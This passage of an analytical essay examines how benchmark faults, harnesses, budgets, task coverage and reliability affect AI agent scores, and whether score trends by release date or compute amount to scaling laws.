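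Faults like these can both hide and exaggerate progress. Suppose 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are sound, 20 have tests that reject correct work, and 10 have tests so lax that any attempt passes.

| Model | Share of tasks it can really do | Sound tasks passed | Strict tasks passed | Lax tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 35 | 0 | 10 | 45% |
| Second | 80% | 56 | 0 | 10 | 66% |
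| Third, which saw the strict tasks' answers in training | 80% | 56 | 20 | 10 | 86% |

The share of tasks the second model can do is 30 points higher than the first model's, but its score is only 21 points higher. The third model can do no more of the tasks than the second, but its score is 20 points higher.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers put the share at 27.4%, and one by engineers at 34.1%. The engineers most often blamed lax tests that could pass incomplete work, citing them in 9.4% of the tasks.

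This casts some doubt on the scores in Hua's study. Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro. If Anthropic used the same public tasks and 30% of them are broken, the model must have passed at least 66% of the broken ones. Lax tests could account for about half of those passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the answers. Neither would help a developer much, so Opus 5.5's lead over older models probably won't fully show up in merged work.

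OpenAI isn't neutral, since it sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check. METR's evidence points the other way. Its maintainers looked at 27 problems on which AI changes had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one. The two results are compatible if OpenAI's sample contained more faulty problems, or if changes that failed a bad test often had other flaws.

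### The harness and the budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the agent has to work out. ARC Prize, which makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results. In the Standard harness, the model carries only the notes it writes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

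| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

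A comparison between models can be badly misleading if the harness changes too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on the same harness is still very large, at 3.0 in log-odds, but the mismatched comparison makes it look like 9.4.

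These games are far from any job, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The harness mattered much less in *ShellBench*, which used 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Across the 11 models run in all five of its harnesses, differences between models explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, while differences between harnesses explained 0.36%. The rest came from chance and from how particular models did in particular harnesses.

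The 95.7% is high partly because the test included some weak models. Among the five best, the choice of model explained 65.6% of the variation and the choice of harness 16.5%. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one harness and trailed it by 7.6 in another, so an employer could pick the wrong model by trusting a score from a harness its staff don't use. The top harness, OpenClaw, won by a hundredth of a point, and several of the paper's authors maintain it.

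The two results probably differ because ShellBench used five complete products that people already use to run agents, while ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. Replacing one good harness with another may change little, but a harness that loses information the model needs can greatly lower the model's score.

The budget can matter just as much. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. In a similar task, published as an example, the agent had to check whether a law firm had recorded its clients' costs correctly. An AI grader checked about 14 criteria per task, and the main score is the average share of criteria that a model met.

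| | Score with a $1 limit per task | Score with a $50 limit | Average spent under the $50 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.8% | 55.2% | $32.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.2% | 51.9% | $5.25 |

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that gave five models different spending limits per task. Fable 5 generates a lot of expensive text as it works, so with a $1 limit it often ran out of money before it could answer. A firm that paid $1 per task would find Muse Spark 1.1 far better. With a $50 limit, Fable 5 would be slightly ahead but would cost six times as much. Most of the five models had stopped improving by the $5 limit.

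A manager who looked only at spending records from real use might wrongly conclude that a bigger budget doesn't help. Under any one limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent the most, because hard tasks take more work and still go wrong more often.

A harness built for accounting raised scores by an average of just 1.2 points, and only one of the eight models clearly improved. Benchek and colleagues think this is because the best models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. In one task, Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

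Users may also run a model at a cheaper setting than the one used for its published score. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 48.9% of attempts at its highest effort and 29.8% at its lowest. The three best models gained only about 3 to 4 points from more effort, so the choice of setting matters most to people who use a mid-range model to save money.

### Work that benchmarks leave out

A higher score may also reflect progress at work that few people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* found that agent benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, mostly programming. These fields employ 7.6% of American workers.

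| Field | Share of its tasks done on a computer | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

These fields are missing because, according to the paper, researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check, not because the work is physical. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but it might take a year to find out whether a manager's reorganisation worked.

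Benchmarks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they test. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for about 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the paper weights each skill by its importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do. Many tasks are also narrow, with 27% needing only one skill.

Suppose a manager spends a tenth of the week on the kind of work that benchmarks test. A model that did all of it perfectly would save at most 10% of the week, and later models couldn't save any more time on that work. The manager would benefit more if the gains carried over to untested work, which is plausible because good programming can help with many other kinds of office work. But benchmark scores don't measure how far the gains carry over.

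The paper's shares are approximate because a language model matched the tasks to occupations, although human reviewers agreed with its choices about 90% of the time. The shares also reflect the number of tasks, not how much attention developers give them. GDPval, for example, contributed only 220 tasks, but it covered more fields than almost any other benchmark, and AI companies take its results seriously.

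### Succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report the average success rate over single attempts, but an employer usually needs the agent to succeed every time. If the chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding k times in a row is

P = p^k

An agent with an 80% success rate would complete the same task five times in a row only 33% of the time. An agent with a 90% success rate would do so 59% of the time, and it would take a success rate of about 98% to do so 90% of the time. The same calculation applies to a long task in which any failed step ruins the result.

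Agents repeat their successes more often than their average pass rate would suggest, because some tasks are easy for them and others nearly impossible. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all three attempts on 24% of tasks and at least one on 95%. The real figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. On about a quarter of the tasks, it passed some attempts and failed others, so a user who had seen it succeed on one of those tasks couldn't count on it succeeding again.

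Accounting results were much worse. None of the nine models completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts, and the best model succeeded at least once on 21.5%. Mercor chose companies whose tasks three strong models had done badly on, so ordinary bookkeeping may be easier. But if a bookkeeper met 55% of the criteria on each task, someone else would still have a lot of work to do.

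In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose noticeably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. The main AI companies' models all had similar results.

Rabanser and colleagues average three measures to get an overall reliability score. Consistency is whether repeated attempts get the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when a tool fails, someone rewords the instructions or a database changes its layout. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They also measured safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results, but left it out of the score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

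Slow growth in this score doesn't mean that agents hardly got better at succeeding repeatedly. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results as

(2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on a task has a consistency of 0.64 both before and after, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost zero to 59%. The measures were designed to be independent of accuracy, so that a weak but dependable agent could score well. The result is therefore better evidence of how far people can rely on agents without checking them than of how much work agents can finish.

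The time people spend checking an agent's work often limits its benefit. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 80 right, but gives no useful sign of which ones. Someone has to check all 100. If the next model gets 90 right, they still have to check all 100, though they have fewer to correct. If the first model had reliably flagged its 20 mistakes, they could have checked only those. Making errors easier to predict could therefore save more time than a 10-point rise in accuracy.

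### The case for trusting the scores

Several of these problems shrink as researchers improve their tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* found only about 60 legal examples, but the newer Harvey LAB has 1,749 legal tasks. Mercor keeps its main accounting tasks secret, which makes leaks less likely. OpenAI says faulty tasks are now much easier to find because AI models can inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts in far more detail than people had time for.

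Scores can also understate what an agent would do for a user. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice, which the instructions required. A user who only wanted a restaurant recommendation would probably have been satisfied. A poor harness can also make scores too low. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

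Benchmarks may also reveal uses that people haven't tried yet. A firm that tested Fable 5 on its accounts with a budget of $1 per task might give up on it, even though the benchmark shows that the same model does far better with a larger budget. Developers may also be able to hand over some of the hard tasks that newer models do better on, but haven't done so.

This argument is reasonable, but people could use it to explain away almost any gap between a score and a result by saying the benefit is still to come. It is more convincing when someone can name the overlooked use and show that an agent does it well enough. It doesn't explain METR's finding that maintainers rejected about half of the finished code they reviewed.

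## Are these curves scaling laws?

To count as a scaling law, a curve of rising scores should meet four requirements, even if it looks a lot like the straight lines that Kaplan's group found for loss. It needs a measured input, such as training compute, that someone can know and change before seeing the result. It needs a stated formula, so that anyone can calculate its predictions. The formula has to be fitted to all the models tested, because a line through only the top scorers is of little use to a buyer judging the next model they might choose. And the formula has to make correct predictions outside the data used to fit it.

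The formulas for loss come fairly close to being scaling laws, and Chinchilla was a successful test of one. Merali's "scaling laws" for productivity are weaker because the effect of compute in the second trial was too uncertain to support a prediction. Some curves for agents and professional tasks come much closer than others.

### A line that can't fall

WorkBench simulates an office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. The agent has 26 tools and 690 tasks. In one task, the agent must check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting about it. After each task, a program checks whether the records are in the correct state.

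*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models released between 2023 and 2026. It calls progress since 2024 smooth, and the line on its chart rises from 31.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 97.7% for Claude Fable 5. But the line shows the best score any model had reached by each date, so it can't fall even when a new model does worse. Only ten of the 24 models set a record, and the line leaves out the other 14, including some of OpenAI's.

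| Model | Release | Tasks completed | Tasks with a harmful action | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.0% | 15.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.3% | 13.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.4% | 18.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 78.6% | 16.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 95.5% |

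GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, which was 18 months older. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 would have raised failures from 108 to 276 out of 690 and made harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, more common.

The setup may explain part of this drop. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scores almost the same as GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 score higher than both. Styles and Miller used one harness for every model but don't report how much reasoning they allowed each one. They also made ten tasks from each template, so a single misunderstanding can make a model fail all ten.

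A frontier line would rise even without progress. Suppose 24 models had scores spread evenly between 30% and 100% and came out in random order, so that newer models were typically no better than older ones. The best score so far would average 65% after the first model, 83% after three, 90% after six and 97% after all 24.

Scores on WorkBench did improve. None of the three models from 2023 and 2024 reached 70%, and eight of the models from 2026 scored above 80%. But even the best score didn't rise steadily. It rose by 0.22 in log-odds over the 11 months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, then by 1.37 over the roughly six and a half months from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about ten times as fast. This may be partly due to the choice of models, because the test included no Claude or Gemini model from before October 2025.

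The benchmark also changed. GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in 2024. When Styles and Miller ran it again, it completed 49% on the old version and 57% on a corrected one. The corrections raised the score by eight points by fixing errors such as rejecting correct charts because their file names gave a different end date, and failing agents for copying the text of an email exactly as the task displayed it. About a quarter of the headline rise from 43% to 98% therefore came without any change of model.

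The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller say they can't separate memorisation from real gains, and advise readers to treat the results over time as an upper bound on progress. They call their frontier line descriptive, which seems right, because it has no formula, includes only the top-scoring models, makes no prediction and uses release date as its only input.

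### What a release date measures

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index also plot models by release date. Release date isn't an input that developers can change to get a better model. Newer models are usually trained with more compute, better methods and different data. Companies may also have given them better harnesses and spent more on each task. A trend by date combines the effects of all these changes, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

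A trend line based only on dates can mislead when conditions change. If companies stopped increasing training compute next year, the line would keep rising at the same rate, while a formula that included compute would predict slower progress.

Release date also leaves much of the difference in ability between models unexplained. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in their general ability, and it can't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month.

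On the Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Record scores rose about 6 points a year for models without reasoning between March 2023 and February 2025, and have risen about 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024.

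The newer line fits its data very well. All 13 record-setters are within about 2.2 points of it, or roughly two months of progress. But the older line, extended to June 2026, gives about 144, far below Fable 5's score of 162.5.

A trend whose slope changes can still follow a law if the formula predicts the change. For example, a formula could have one term for compute used to train models to predict text and another for compute used to train them to reason. Scores could then rise faster once companies started training models to reason, without any change to the formula. The index has no such terms, so Epoch AI could identify the break only after reasoning models had appeared. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the slope could change again, at least for one company.

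The index's trend also leaves out most models. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scores 143.6, which is lower than o3's 147.1 from April 2025. A company might sensibly choose a quick, cheap model like this, but the trend doesn't predict how good such a model will be.

Epoch AI publishes forecasts that readers can check against later models. It forecasts that the next record-setting model will score 165.3 if it is released on 3 September 2026, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. For a release on 1 January 2027, the forecast is about 170, with a range of 166 to 176. These ranges apply only to a model that sets a record, so a long period without one wouldn't count against the forecasts. Between 9 June and 13 August 2026, the trend line rose by 2.5 points, but no model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5.

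### How well do forecasts from dates work?

A trend can be useful for forecasting without being a law. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two of them go straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four first estimate a model's general ability:

z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

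Here x is the compute (on a logarithmic scale) or the date, z is the estimated ability, and c, d, e and f are constants. To estimate ability, they used either a combined score on several benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted each formula to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks that don't involve agents. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points.

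| Method | Error using compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, all models | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Direct, record-setters only | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score, record-setters only | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through Elo ratings, record-setters only | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Compute gave better predictions than the date across all models, but the most accurate method for record-setters used the date. This makes sense because the best model of any month tends to have both the latest methods and a lot of compute, while many weaker models come out in the same month. So a forecaster could reasonably prefer the date even though it explains less. The error estimates for record-setters are rough because there were few to test.

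In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used dates and Elo ratings to forecast agents' scores. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The actual best was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's February 2026 review. The best public harness had started from 62.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so agents made about three-quarters of the predicted gain.

That is a fairly good result for a forecast almost a year ahead. The miss may also be due more to the benchmark than to the agents. The formula set the maximum score at 100%, but faulty problems may have lowered it to about 84%.

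In a simple harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 33% on the same benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses, but not until January 2028 with the simple one. The choice of harness therefore mattered about as much as nearly two years of expected model progress, so a forecast needs to specify the harness as well as the date and score.

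Forecasts for harder work were much less precise. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering, Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Other forecasts have been too low, including those for MMLU and the straight line through GDPval's early scores, which was low by a few points. The MIT group's projection for 2030 also extends a trend by date, and no one will be able to check it fully for years.

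### Curves with a real input

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closest to meeting all four requirements. They studied about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks, none of which tests agents. For each benchmark, they fitted the curve

q(C) = y₀ + Lσ(a + b log₁₀ C)

where C is the compute used to train the original model, before any fine-tuning. y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the distance from there to the highest, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. q is a score that only 2% of models with that much compute should beat. With 10²⁴ calculations, for instance, it is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

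Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A second measure, which penalises curves that are too high, also stayed stable on those four. The first measure can't rule out that problem, because a curve drawn above every model would score 100%, only two points from the target. Across all six benchmarks, including compute reduced the error on the second measure by about a fifth compared with using one fixed score for every model.

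Mathematics scores kept rising above the curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between their earliest and latest data. Some of the later models may have had more training compute, which depends on more than model size. Even so, a company that budgeted for a much larger model based on the early scores might have wasted a lot of money.

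The tests between periods also covered only amounts of compute already in the older data. They show that the curve can hold for newer models, but they don't test whether it holds for larger ones, which a company planning its largest model yet needs to know.

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures its input, the number of training tasks, and uses tasks much closer to professional work. The researchers used AI to build over 110,000 practice tasks, such as choosing a supplier of shipping cartons, across 612 occupations. They had GLM-5.3 do the tasks, then trained smaller, weaker models to imitate its work. In their main experiment, they trained the same small model on different numbers of tasks and measured its Elo rating on GDPval-AA, a benchmark judged by AI.

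| Training tasks | Elo rating | Gain per 1,000 extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 879 | |
| 5,000 | 1326 | 89 |
| 30,000 | 1483 | 6.3 |
| 75,000 | 1552 | 1.5 |
| 110,000 | 1565 | 0.4 |

On the usual Elo scale, the fully trained model should beat the original about 98% of the time, but it should beat the version trained on 75,000 tasks only 52% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand tasks.

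The main text describes these diminishing returns without fitting a formula, but a simple one fits fairly well. A logarithmic curve through the results for 5,000 and 30,000 tasks predicts a rating of 1597 at 110,000 tasks, 32 points above the actual 1565. The 30,000-task rating alone has a margin of error of about 27 points, so this gap doesn't clearly rule out the curve. A proper test would require stating the formula before training the larger model.

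The number of tasks isn't enough to predict the result, though. When Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, demonstrate the same 30,000 tasks, the trained model scored only 1248. That is 235 points lower than with GLM-5.3 as the teacher, and lower than when GLM-5.3 demonstrated just 5,000 tasks. Both trained models scored about 170 points below their teachers, so the teacher's ability probably limits how much extra tasks can help. A formula would need to include that ability too, and a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to copy.

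| Curve | Measured input | Stated formula | Fitted to all models | Correct predictions on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles and Miller | Release date only | None | No | None made |
| Epoch AI | Release date only | Straight line | No | Forecasts run to January 2027 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, agents | Release date only | Straight line, then S-curve | Partly | Too high on SWE-bench Verified |
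| Zhang and colleagues | Training compute | S-curve | Yes, but it predicts only the top scores | Four of six benchmarks, within the compute range tested |
| Zeng and colleagues | Number of training tasks | None in the main text | One model at each data size | None made |

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

The best argument for expecting a law is that a model's scores on different tests tend to rise together. In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* used simple benchmarks and much weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on two collections of agent tasks. *PACE* (2026) argues that this is plausible because fixing a software fault takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests measure each of these skills separately.

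Zhu found a similar pattern in newer models. The average of a model's other benchmark scores explained 77% of the variation on four benchmarks of professional or agent work, including GDPval-AA. Release date and training scale explained only 46%. However, the averages included the other professional benchmarks, and all the scores came from one leaderboard on one day. This method can estimate a missing score for an existing model, but it can't predict what next year's model will score.

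Predictions for individual tasks are much less reliable. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a formula that links a model's loss to its average performance, but left predicting single tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved.

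Small changes to an experiment could also change the shape of the curve. On a test of common sense, one research group's models got better and then worse, while another group's improved steadily. Both groups used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Someone who saw only the second group's results would have been too confident about the first group's models.

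Strict pass-or-fail metrics, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for apparent jumps, explain some of these irregularities. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing the metric carefully only reduces the problem. The same paper cites evidence that loss matches ability well across models of different sizes and designs, as long as they are trained on the same data. AI companies change their training data from one model to the next, so they can't count on this relationship.

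The 39% figure shouldn't be applied directly to agents. Lourie and colleagues studied language models on established question-and-answer tests, and their data came from only two projects. They also counted a task as unpredictable if its scores followed an S-curve, because such a curve is hard to extend from its early part. Better methods might make more of these tasks predictable.

Still, an employer usually cares about particular tasks, and an average can hide what happens to them. Suppose a firm uses an agent for ten tasks. A new model scores 10 points better on six, the same on two and 5 points worse on the other two. The average rises by 5 points, as a formula may have predicted, but the staff responsible for the two tasks that got worse would be better off keeping the old model.
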